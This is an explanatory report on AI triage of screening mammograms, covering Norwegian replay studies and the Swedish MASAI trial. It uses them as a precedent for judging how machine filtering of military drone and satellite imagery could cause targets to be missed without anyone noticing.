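# AI triage of medical images as a precedent for machine-filtered human review of military sensor data

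## How machine triage works in medical screening and in military sensor analysis

Machine triage uses software to divide human attention among more images than people have time to study. The software, called a triage classifier, scores each image or stretch of video, and the score determines how many people look at it, or how soon. Breast screening programmes use triage classifiers on mammograms, the X-ray images in which radiologists look for early cancers in women without symptoms. Emergency departments use the classifiers to move urgent scans up a radiologist's worklist. Military and intelligence agencies apply similar software to drone video and satellite images, in a field called intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR).

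In both medical screening and military sensor analysis, people give less attention to items that score low, so they are less likely to notice when the classifier has scored an item too low. Medical researchers have measured these mistakes, in some cases with trials that count the cancers a workflow missed. This makes breast screening an attractive precedent for studying software that triages sensor data for analysts.

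### One mammogram through a European programme

BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, invites about 680,000 women aged 50 to 69 to a mammogram every two years. Staff take four images per exam, with each breast viewed from above and at an angle from the side. Two radiologists then read the exam independently, a practice called double reading that is standard in most organised European programmes. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the exam goes to a consensus discussion, where two or three radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

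Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) report in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that in Norway in 2024, 7.2% of exams went to consensus discussion, 3.2% ended in recall and 0.63% in a cancer diagnosis. Half of all readings took 25 seconds or less, whereas a recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time.

Other programmes settle disagreements differently. In the Netherlands, according to *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, the second reader may look again knowing the first reader's decision, the two may try to agree, or a third radiologist may arbitrate. In Córdoba, Spain, there is no discussion, and either reader alone can recall the woman, according to *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)*. These rules determine what a programme loses when triage drops a reader. Córdoba loses one of two people who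 can trigger a recall, and Norway loses one of two people who can send the exam to discussion.

A recalled woman has more imaging and, if the suspicion persists, a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for a pathologist to examine. *Comparisons of assessment pathways after abnormal mammography screening*, a study of Denmark, Norway and Spain, followed recalled women for up to two years, until doctors diagnosed cancer or ruled it out. A cancer diagnosed after recall is called a screen-detected cancer.

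Most women receive a negative result, but doctors diagnose some of them with cancer before their next screen, after symptoms appear. Such cancers are called interval cancers, whether the readers missed them or they arose later. Hospitals report each diagnosis to a cancer registry, and the screening programme can match the registry's records against its own. In Sweden, the national breast cancer register receives 98.5% of its cases within a year of diagnosis, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* of AI-assisted mammography.

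Radiologists can also re-examine earlier mammograms. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* reports that in the Dutch programme, two screening radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of women whose cancer was found at a later round, to judge whether it was already visible and should have led to a recall. These checks are imperfect. *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, a review of 26 European studies, found that definitions of interval cancer varied widely and that few studies clearly reported how they had linked registry and screening data. Still, a programme can learn of its misses without depending on the people or software that made them.

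### Three ways to route an exam

A triage classifier scores each exam after the images are taken and before the first reading. The programme sets the threshold score at which an exam's routing changes. The programme's choice among three designs determines what happens to exams below the threshold.

Under reduced reading, low-scoring exams get fewer human readers, but at least one. Linköping University Hospital in Sweden introduced a commercial classifier in 2021 and chose to keep double reading only for exams scoring 8 to 10, which the Swedish cost-effectiveness analysis put at 30% of the total. MASAI, a large randomised Swedish trial, tested this kind of design.

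Under removal from reading, the programme files low-scoring exams as normal and no human looks at them. European law on this is unsettled. Hovda and colleagues understand the European Union's AI Act to require that humans oversee AI decisions in health care, so replacing one reader would be the furthest step now allowed. They add that much depends on how regulators define "overseen", and that the definition might one day allow software alone to read low-risk mammograms.

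When triage software reorders the queue, radiologists still read every exam but start with the high-scoring ones. This changes little in screening, since women wait days for their results anyway (Danish law allows ten working days). In an emergency department, an hour can matter a great deal because a patient in the queue may have a brain bleed.

A classifier's error therefore has different consequences in each case. If it gives a low score to an exam that contains a cancer, one radiologist can still catch it under reduced reading. Under removal, nobody reads the exam, and the cancer is found later, either between screenings as an interval cancer or at the next round. Reordering delays the reading, provided that someone eventually reaches the bottom of the list.

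A workflow that cuts reading but raises more false alarms can easily take more human time than it frees. Hovda and colleagues calculated that, at one minute per reading, screen-reading takes up 6.5 man-years of radiologists' work annually in Norway, or only 9% of the total workload at the country's breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with software would halve that. But if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, follow-up would take another 4.6 man-years, more than the software had saved.

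### Counting what a workflow misses

Results from the Norwegian programme for 2017 to 2021 illustrate the basic measures. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* reports a recall rate of 3.3%, with 6.2 screen-detected and 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 exams. The figures below scale these results to 10,000 exams and count every interval cancer as a miss.

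| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| No cancer | 268 | 9,652 | 9,920 |
| Total | 330 | 9,670 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items that are true cases, here 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the workflow finds, here 62 of 80, or 77.5%. Specificity is the share of items without the condition that the workflow passes as negative, here 9,652 of 9,920, or 97.3%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to useless when cases are this rare, because a program that called every exam normal would be right 99.2% of the time and find no cancer.

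The 77.5% sensitivity needs careful interpretation because, like any sensitivity figure in screening, it depends on how long and how thoroughly people are followed up. Some of the 18 interval cancers did not exist or were not visible on the day of the screen, so no reader could have found them. Other cancers may have been present but caused no symptoms until the next screening round, where they would count as successes.

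To illustrate with invented figures, a triage classifier might remove from human reading the 7,000 of the 10,000 exams that score below its threshold, with 5 of the 80 cancers among them. The classifier's own sensitivity is then 75 out of 80, about 94%, but this can't be compared with the sensitivity of the human workflow, because radiologists still have to read the other 3,000 exams and will miss some of the cancers there. The programme loses only the cancers among the 7,000 that its radiologists would otherwise have found. If there are 3 of these, and nothing else changes, the programme's sensitivity falls from 62 out of 80 to 59 out of 80. A lower threshold would miss fewer cancers but leave more exams to read. A programme can't adopt a threshold from elsewhere without checking it, because, as Hovda and colleagues note, the right value may vary with the incidence of cancer, the women's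 age and breast density, the equipment and the expertise of the radiologists.

A programme could check for missed cancers by having someone read a random sample of the exams the classifier filed. With 5 cancers among 7,000 filed exams, a sample of 1,000 has a 46% chance of containing none of them, so even a flawless auditor would find no cancers nearly half the time. Cancer is already rare in screening and much rarer among the filed exams, so spot checks have to be very large to detect misses. Interval cancers matter so much to the medical evidence because they come to light without anyone rereading the filed exams.

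### One stretch of drone video through an analysis cell

Military imagery passes through a comparable chain. *Collection Management*, training material from the U.S. emergency-management agency FEMA, lists five phases for remote-sensing data: tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. Exploitation is the analysis, which corresponds to the radiologist's reading. The U.S. Air Force's version of the process, in the doctrine publication *AFDP 2-0 Intelligence*, also includes continuous evaluation and feedback.

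RAND's *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), written for the US Air Force, is old but remains the best public description of the work inside an analysis cell. When a ground commander wants a road watched, a pilot and a sensor operator, possibly on another continent, steer the drone and aim its camera. Seconds later, the video reaches a ground station, where a crew of three or four works on it. At least one "eyes-on" analyst watches the screen continuously. Another uses chat rooms to pass observations to the pilot, the sensor operator and the unit on the ground. A supervisor oversees them. Crew members often paste the chat text straight into their report.

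In 2012, Air Force analysts watched all the video as it came in, without help from a classifier. RAND did not expect this to last, because new wide-area cameras could each deliver the equivalent of many ordinary video feeds. Staffing every such feed in the usual way would have required up to 117,000 people by 2015, a third of the Air Force's active-duty strength. RAND itself called this a "scare number". A year later, an Air Force official said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Focusing ISR* that the service had roughly 6,000 analysts and would need more than 100,000 by about 2015, but was not going to get them.

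RAND proposed "PED triage" (processing, exploitation and dissemination), in which supervisors would decide which video needed to be watched live and which could be reviewed later, mostly in fast-forward. It also anticipated software that would monitor the feeds and direct analysts only to the interesting segments, but judged the technology unready. Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013), in *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, likewise recommended that software focus analysts' attention on significant frames, and that the military test such systems on footage whose contents it already knew.

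That software is now in use. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery for the American government and runs the imagery side of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes how automatic detection picks out objects in images and video, sends tip-offs to analysts and directs them to abnormal or significant activity. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, explained in GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that people label objects in existing images, engineers build a model from the labels, and the model processes new data to produce detections that humans can use. For a satellite image, the sequence would be collection, automatic detection, queuing, an analyst's judgement and a report.

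Each of the three routing designs fits into that sequence. Removal from reading would come straight after automatic detection, if images and video segments without a detection were archived and nobody opened them. RAND's idea of software that sends analysts only to the interesting segments is an example of this design, unless somebody later reviews the rest.

Reordering would put the images that contain detections at the front of the queue. The Norwegian programme's radiologists get through all their exams, but NGA already receives more data than its analysts can process, and it expects that the volume may triple within five to ten years. When a queue never empties, the items at the back go unread, so reordering has the same effect as removing them, even though nobody chose to do so.

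Reduced reading would apply to the crew watching the feeds. There is less human attention to cut than in Europe's screening programmes, because the crew RAND described needed only one analyst watching the screen at any time, while each mammogram has two independent readers. A cell can therefore reduce attention to a low-scoring feed only by asking one analyst to watch several feeds at once. RAND cites British experiments from the 1970s in which observers watched staged prison footage for suspicious incidents. They caught every incident with one screen, 83 to 84% with four or nine screens, and no more than 64% with sixteen.

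Automation can also extend to distributing finished intelligence products. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA had begun labeling AI-generated products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and that "no human hands" took part in applying the label or sending the products out.

### Why look to medicine

Targets are rare in both breast screening and military sensor analysis, so people spend most of their time on images that contain no target. Both also have too few trained readers. Norway and much of Europe lack breast radiologists, just as the Air Force lacked analysts. Many other jobs also involve watching for rare events with too few staff, but breast screening stands out because so many researchers have tested triage there and then waited to learn which women had cancer. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations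 of the European Society of Breast Imaging, judged the evidence for AI in mammographic screening the most robust in their field, though data on long-term outcomes were still lacking.

We need to know from that evidence what is lost when a machine decides what people look at, and whether anyone would find out. The loss is the number of true cases that people would have found under the old arrangement but miss under the new one. Counting those cases requires a way to check the low-scoring items that doesn't depend on the classifier. Cancer registries provide one, because a tumour that everyone overlooked will usually cause symptoms eventually. In military surveillance, a truck that crossed an unwatched frame of video may leave no trace anywhere else.

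## Replaying past mammograms through a filter

The easiest way to estimate how many cancers a triage classifier would miss is to run it on old exams whose outcomes the screening programme already knows. Researchers have the software score every exam in an archive, assume that nobody read the lowest-scoring share, and count the cancers in it. This changes no woman's care, and a single study can cover many years of screening. Cordova and colleagues recommended much the same test for drone video, advising the military to try its software on footage with known contents.

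*A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms*, a 2019 simulation, shows how the method works. It used a model trained on one group of women and tested on 26,540 mammograms from 7,176 others, whose cancers were traced through a regional tumour registry. Exams that the model classified as cancer free counted as negative readings. All other exams kept the original radiologist's verdict, so a replay involves no new human readings.

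### What a filter costs

A filter that removes low-scoring exams from reading will discard some of an archive's screen-detected cancers and some of its interval cancers. Only the screen-detected cancers count as a loss, because radiologists had already read the interval-cancer exams as normal.

The loss is therefore the number of cancers the filter discards, multiplied by the share of them that radiologists would have found. Suppose that 100 women in a programme have cancer, that radiologists find 75 of the cancers, and that the filter discards 10 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 90%. The loss at that sensitivity depends on which cancers the filter discards. If the filter's mistakes were unrelated to the radiologists' mistakes, radiologists would have found about 75% of the discarded cancers, and the programme would lose seven or eight. It would lose none if the filter discarded only cancers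 that radiologists also overlook, and all ten if radiologists would have found every discarded cancer.

In mammography, software and radiologists are likely to make overlapping errors because they work from the same images. Neither can find a tumour that dense tissue hides completely or that has not formed yet.

### The early simulations

Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, gathered 2,652 exams from nine earlier experiments in which 101 radiologists had read mammograms. A commercial program called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of normal exams expected at each score. Leaving exams scored 1 to 5 unread would have cut reading by 47% and discarded 7% of the exams with cancer. If only exams scored 1 or 2 were left unread, those figures would have been 17% and 1%.

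A quarter of the exams contained cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in screening, and about half came from ordinary clinical practice. Doctors had found some of the cancers by touch or ultrasound, so a radiologist with only the mammogram might have missed them anyway. Nine cancers scored 1 or 2, and all six radiologists who read the exam shown in the paper had missed its cancer. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore thought their percentages probably overstated the loss of cancers that screening would have found.

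They also reported that the radiologists' average performance, measured by the area under the ROC curve, hardly changed at almost any threshold. This area is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen exam with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen exam without it. The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because discarding a harmless exam that radiologists would have suspected raises the area and can offset a discarded cancer, but doesn't help the woman who has that cancer.

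In 2020, Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues also used the high scores. In their simulation, nobody read the lowest-scoring exams, radiologists read the rest as usual, and the women with the highest scores among those the radiologists cleared got more sensitive tests. According to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, radiologists could have skipped more than 60% of the exams, which came from over 7,000 women, without missing any cancers. Health Imaging's *AI triage tool cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by more than 50%* adds that the software could have spotted 27% of later cancers in the small group with the highest scores. "Without missing any cancers" can refer only to cancers that radiologists had found at that screen. The data also contained cancers that surfaced later, which the extra tests were meant to catch.

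Other replays reduced radiologists' reading by similarly large amounts. AuntMinnieEurope's *Novel research from Spain underlines potential of breast AI* (2021) reported that researchers in Córdoba found software could have spared radiologists over 70% of nearly 16,000 exams without reducing sensitivity. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation in which software filed the normal exams and recalled the most suspicious ones without a radiologist. This arrangement cut reading by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, and its sensitivity was no worse than the radiologists' within the study's margin.

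Some simulations tested reduced reading instead. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* summarises work by Balta and colleagues, who found that using a single reader for scores of 1 to 7 would have cut the workload by 32.6% without missing any screen-detected cancers. The British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, modelled two such workflows at different thresholds. One saved 44% of the workload and missed one cancer that double reading had found, and the other saved 37% and missed none.

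These workload reductions can't be used to rank the software, because each programme chooses its own reduction when it sets the threshold. For this reason, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, does not average them. A useful result has to report both the workload reduction and the share of cancers discarded, but small studies contain too few discarded cancers to measure that share well.

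### A million exams from Norway

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) used data from ten breast centres between 2004 and 2021. Double reading had found 5,977 cancers at the time, and another 1,812 appeared within two years as interval cancers. The researchers then ran the images through Vara, a commercial system that gives each exam two scores, one designed to pick out normal exams and the other to pick out likely cancers.

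The table shows what different filters would have discarded. The last column gives the number of additional exams left unread at each step for every additional screen-detected cancer missed.

| Lowest-scoring share left unread | Screen-detected cancers discarded (of 5,977) | Interval cancers discarded (of 1,812) | All cancers discarded (of 7,789) | Additional exams spared per additional screen-detected cancer lost |
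|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 342 | 363 | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 | 625 | 732 | 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 | 838 | 1,038 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 1,539 | 460 |

If the filter had discarded 70% of the exams, radiologists would have had about 712,000 fewer to read, and the programme would have missed 107 (1.8%) of the cancers it found at screening, or one for about every 6,650 exams left unread. Discarding 70% of the exams at random would have missed about 4,200 cancers. Counting every interval cancer as a miss, Hovda and colleagues estimate that the programme's sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%.

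The loss is small largely because the machine and the radiologists tended to miss the same cancers. If their errors had been unrelated, the radiologists would have found 76.7% of the 732 discarded cancers, or about 562. They had actually found 107, or 15%. This overlap weakens as the filter discards more exams. Radiologists had found 6% of the cancers in the lowest-scoring half of the exams, but 27% of those in the lowest-scoring 90%.

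Each further step therefore frees less time for each cancer missed. At one minute per reading and two readings per exam, filtering out the first 50% of exams frees about 800 hours of radiologists' time per missed cancer. Going from 80% to 90% frees only 15 hours. A programme that reports only the average loss at its chosen threshold will overlook how much worse the trade-off is in the last step.

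Of the 107 cancers lost at 70%, 91 were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue. Their median diameter was 10 mm, compared with 13 mm for invasive cancers among the top-scoring 3% of exams. In 40 of the 107 cases, one radiologist had scored the exam as negative and the other as probably benign, so the diagnosis had depended on one radiologist's mild suspicion. In 12 cases, however, both radiologists had rated the suspicion of cancer as at least intermediate. Hovda and colleagues write that the software should most likely have scored these exams higher.

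Such errors may occur partly because radiologists compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, and a shape that looks harmless by itself can become suspicious if it wasn't there two years before. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 24 screen-detected cancers that Transpara had scored from 1 to 7. Compared with the earlier images, 14 were new lesions and five were asymmetries that had developed over time. The version of Transpara that Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues had tested used only the current exam, and they expected earlier images to improve it.

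Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, ran Transpara on 99,489 exams from two of Norway's breast centres. Discarding exams that scored 1 to 7 would have cut reading by 70.8% and lost 21 of 688 screen-detected cancers, or 3.1%. The discarded exams also included 64 of the 195 interval cancers, bringing the loss to 9.6% of all cancers. The larger study's filter lost nearly the same share, 9.4%, when it discarded 70% of exams. Transpara discarded relatively more of the cancers that radiologists had found, although 21 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

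### Three percentages for one pile of exams

The Norwegian filter at 70% discards 1.8% of the screen-detected cancers, 34.5% of the interval cancers and 9.4% of all cancers. Each figure is correct, but a reader who confuses them can judge the filter either almost harmless or dangerous.

A programme deciding whether to stop reading low-scoring exams needs the 1.8% figure, which is the share of the cancers it now finds that it would miss. The figure can't show whether the software is better or worse than the radiologists, because it is calculated only from cancers the radiologists found, which automatically gives them a score of 100%.

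The 34.5% limits how much software could improve on human reading. Two radiologists had read each of these 1,812 exams, and none of the readings had led to a cancer diagnosis. After filtering, 1,187 of the exams would still reach a reader, and a high score might draw attention to some of the cancers. No reader would see the other 625, so a score could not help find cancers in them. Treating the 34.5% as harm done by the filter would blame the software for errors that the radiologists also made and for tumours that did not yet exist on the day of the exam.

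The 9.4% is the share of cancers, found at screening or within two years of it, that would have been in exams no person had looked at. This matters for accountability, even though most of the women with these cancers would have received a negative result under the old system too, because their doctors could no longer tell them that two radiologists had looked and seen nothing.

It also makes a live programme harder to audit. In a replay, the researchers know which 107 of the 732 cancers the radiologists had found. In a live programme, nobody reads the discarded exams, so auditors cannot tell which cancers radiologists would have found unless someone goes back and reviews the images.

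A cancer registry might not reveal the loss either. If all 107 cancers were diagnosed before the next screen, the number of interval cancers would rise by 6%. A programme with 100,000 exams would normally have about 178 interval cancers. The filter would add at most 10 or 11, which is less than the typical chance variation of about 13 in either direction. Registries record individual cancers reliably, but a programme of this size could lose 1.8% of its screen-detected cancers without a visible change in its statistics.

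### How many interval cancers could anyone have seen?

How many of the 625 discarded interval cancers could have been caught at screening depends on what was visible on the mammograms at the time. Radiologists have studied this by re-examining mammograms taken before interval cancers were diagnosed. They call an exam a true negative if it shows no sign of the cancer even in hindsight, and a false negative if readers missed or misjudged a clear finding. Exams with minimal signs fall in between, because the traces are too faint for missing them to count as an error.

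Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, reviewed 429 interval cancers from southern Sweden. They classed 61% as true negatives, 26% as minimal signs and 13% as false negatives, so 39% were visible in retrospect. The AI software Transpara gave a third of the exams its top score of 10. In 83 of those, or 19% of all 429, the cancer was visible in retrospect and the software had marked it correctly.

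The software tended to give higher scores to interval cancers that were more visible on the earlier mammogram. On its finer scale, the median score was 6.7 for true negatives, 9.0 for minimal signs and 9.7 for false negatives. The interval cancers discarded by a filter that removes low scores should therefore mostly be ones that nobody could have seen.

*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, August 2026), a smaller review, lets us check this directly with 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian trial of tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices. Nineteen of the exams had scores of 1 to 7, the range that Bergan and colleagues discarded in their simulation. The radiologists classed 12 of these as true negatives and one as a false negative. The other seven false negatives scored 8 or more, so the filter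 would have left them for a person to read.

Reviewers who know that every woman developed cancer are likely to see more than they would have at the original screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reduced this bias by mixing Swiss interval cancers with 90 normal exams and not telling three radiologists where the cancers were. The study also tested a program, ProFound AI, which could score 119 of the interval cancers. The radiologists found that 37 of those 119 (31%) warranted further investigation. The program gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51% of these 37 but only 13% of the rest, the same rate as in a population without breast cancer. Apparently, it could not detect most of the cancers that the radiologists could not see.

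The tumours in the large Norwegian replay fit this pattern. Among the invasive interval cancers in exams that the 70% filter discarded, 39% were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking grade, and 19% were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Among those in the top-scoring 3% of exams, the shares were 25% and 7%. Hovda and colleagues take this to mean that the cancers neither radiologists nor software detected were fast-growing. Many may have been tiny or absent at screening.

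It is harder to say how many interval cancers the software could have caught earlier, because the answer depends on whether non-specific signs count. Koch and colleagues started from 305 interval cancers, of which Transpara had given 122 its top score. They reviewed 120 of these and found that it had marked the correct place in 93. The radiologists saw a clear finding, or a subtle one they considered significant, in only 25 of those, or 8% of the 305. Adding the correctly marked exams with non-specific signs brings the share to 18%, close to the Swedish 19%.

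*Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* examines images taken years before a screen-detected cancer. Even when either of two AI models had marked where the cancer later appeared four years ahead, radiologists classed 89% of the exams as true negatives or as having only non-specific signs, for which a radiologist might not recall a woman.

### What a replay can't measure

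A replay assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams as they did in the full, unsorted stream. The Norwegian filter would raise the rate of screen-detected cancers from 6 per 1,000 exams to about 19 per 1,000 exams left to read. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues suggested that readers might find more cancers when cancers are more common, and that a programme could also choose to recall women more readily. Their simulation left out both effects, and measuring them requires new readings.

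The researchers also choose the cut-off after seeing all the scores. In the Norwegian study, the lowest 70% means the lowest 70% of those million exams. A live programme has to set the cut-off score in advance and apply it to women it hasn't yet screened, perhaps on different equipment. Bergan and colleagues found that Transpara gave its top score to 94.8% of screen-detected cancers in Stavanger but 85.6% in Bergen, although both cities belong to the same national programme and use machines from the same manufacturer. So the same cut-off may be safer in one place than in another.

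Replays also leave out exams that the software can't process. The large Norwegian study included only exams with exactly four images. In the Swiss review, the software could score only 119 of 242 interval-cancer exams, because the rest were taken on incompatible machines. In a live programme, the safe choice is to have people read such exams, which reduces the amount of work the software saves.

The biggest gap concerns exams that only the software would have flagged. In the million-exam study, the top-scoring 1% of exams included 147 interval cancers, 96 of them in exams that neither radiologist had selected for consensus discussion. Discussing the whole top 1% would have raised the consensus rate only from 8.8% to 9.2%. On paper, finding those 96 cancers would almost make up for the 107 that the filter loses.

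But the evidence for the two numbers is different. Doctors had diagnosed the 107 cancers after recalling the women. Nobody had followed up the software's flags in the 96 exams, and the software gave no location, so it may have reacted to something other than the cancer. A consensus panel might have dismissed a flag, or further tests might have found nothing. Of the other 51 women, whose exams a radiologist had selected for discussion, the programme had already recalled 21, and their tests came back negative.

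A replay also doesn't show how much work the false alarms would cause. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 exams that two AI models had both placed in their top 5% of risk scores. The original readers had passed these exams, and no cancer appeared within six years. In about 70% of them, the models had marked only calcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that are often harmless. The reviewers scored 56 of 60 exams as negative when they had earlier mammograms for comparison, but only 35 of 60 when they didn't. In Norway, the other 25 would have gone to consensus discussion. The reviewers also knew that none of these women had cancer, so radiologists who saw the same flags in live screening would probably have sent more exams to discussion.

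## The randomised trial of one reader instead of two

To learn how radiologists read in practice once software has sorted their exams, researchers must change the workflow for some women but not others. A team led by Lund University did this in Sweden with the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. When its last results appeared in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported results, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Women were randomly assigned to one workflow or the other, so the two groups should have been alike in every other way. A before-and-after comparison, such as the one from the Danish programme, can't guarantee this.

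### How the trial worked

At four sites in southwest Sweden, 106,106 women came for screening and 172 declined to take part. Software in the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the other 105,934 after their images were taken. The researchers later excluded 19, which left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

Two radiologists read each exam in the control group. The second could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in this part of Sweden, whereas in Norway the two readers work independently. MASAI therefore compared AI-supported reading with double reading in which the second opinion may be a weaker safeguard than an independent one.

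In the AI group, one radiologist read the exams that Transpara scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The share of exams that scored 10 was 7.2%, lower than the expected 10%. Another 0.7% got no score, mostly because the software failed, and two radiologists read those. The researchers counted the women with unscored exams in the AI group, so the results include the failures that replays leave out.

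This was reduced reading, but besides setting the number of readers, the software showed radiologists each exam's score as they read it. For scores of 8 to 10, it also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists turned on after first looking without them. The worklist flagged roughly the top 1% of exams, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

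The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's exams to read, so they always knew which method they were using. The table gives the final counts, which the team published in three stages.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
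| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Fewer readings, then more cancers

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, published in 2023, was the trial's first report and a safety check on the first 80,033 women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues had feared that a single reader would find fewer cancers, and could have halted the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), so they claimed only that detection was similar. Radiologists in the AI group had done 44.3% fewer readings.

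The report also shows where the AI group's 244 cancers were.

| Score | Exams | Readers | Cancers found | Exams per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Exams that scored 1 to 7 made up 76% of the total and contained six of the cancers that radiologists found, or 2.5%. In the Norwegian replay by Bergan and colleagues, the same scores covered 71% of exams and 3.1% of screen-detected cancers. The live result is close to the simulated one, but each of the six cancers was found by a single reader who knew the score was low, and two readers might have found more. The researchers did not run the software on the control group's exams during the trial, so they had no count from that group to compare with the six.

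Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported results for all the women. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, an increase of 29% that chance is unlikely to explain (95% interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 58 more small invasive tumours (up to 20 mm), which made up most of the increase, but about the same number of larger ones (44 compared with 48).

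It also had more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue (68 compared with 45). Some of these would never have harmed the woman, and finding them (overdiagnosis) leads to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues report no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, but concede that some of the additional intermediate-grade cases could be overdiagnosed.

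The gain in detection grew from 20% in the first report to 29% in the second. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software and trusting it more. Subtracting the first report's counts from the second's gives detection rates for the later participants of roughly 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 4.6 in the control group. These rates are based on only 94 and 59 cancers, so the apparent improvement could also be due to chance.

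False alarms did not use up the time saved. At 50 exams an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, 48,444 fewer readings would free about 970 hours. The AI group had 83 more recalls, which would take less than a tenth of that time at the Norwegian estimate of an hour each. Nearly all the additional recalls found a cancer.

### Were there fewer interval cancers?

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that a workflow misses fewer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the rate in January 2026, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

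MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. This is a sensible aim when the new method's main advantage is that it saves work. Before starting, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they would accept, at 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women at the control group's rate. The margin was their judgement of how many extra interval cancers the saved reading would justify.

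The AI group had 82 interval cancers, or 1.55 per 1,000 women, and the control group had 93, or 1.76 per 1,000. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.88, hence the widely reported 12% reduction. But these counts are small, and a repeat of the trial would produce somewhat different ones. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

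Whether the trial supports a claim depends on the upper end of that range, the worst result still compatible with the data.

| Claim about AI-supported reading | Upper limit needed | Does 1.18 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20% more interval cancers | Below 1.20 | Yes |
| At most 10% more interval cancers | Below 1.10 | No |
| Fewer interval cancers | Below 1.00 | No |
| At least 12% fewer interval cancers | Below 0.88 | No |

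The trial narrowly met its preset criterion. By the standard formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. With 93 cases in each group, the limit would have been about 1.33 and the trial would have failed. It was too small to show that two equally good methods were equivalent within 20%, and it succeeded because the AI group happened to do better.

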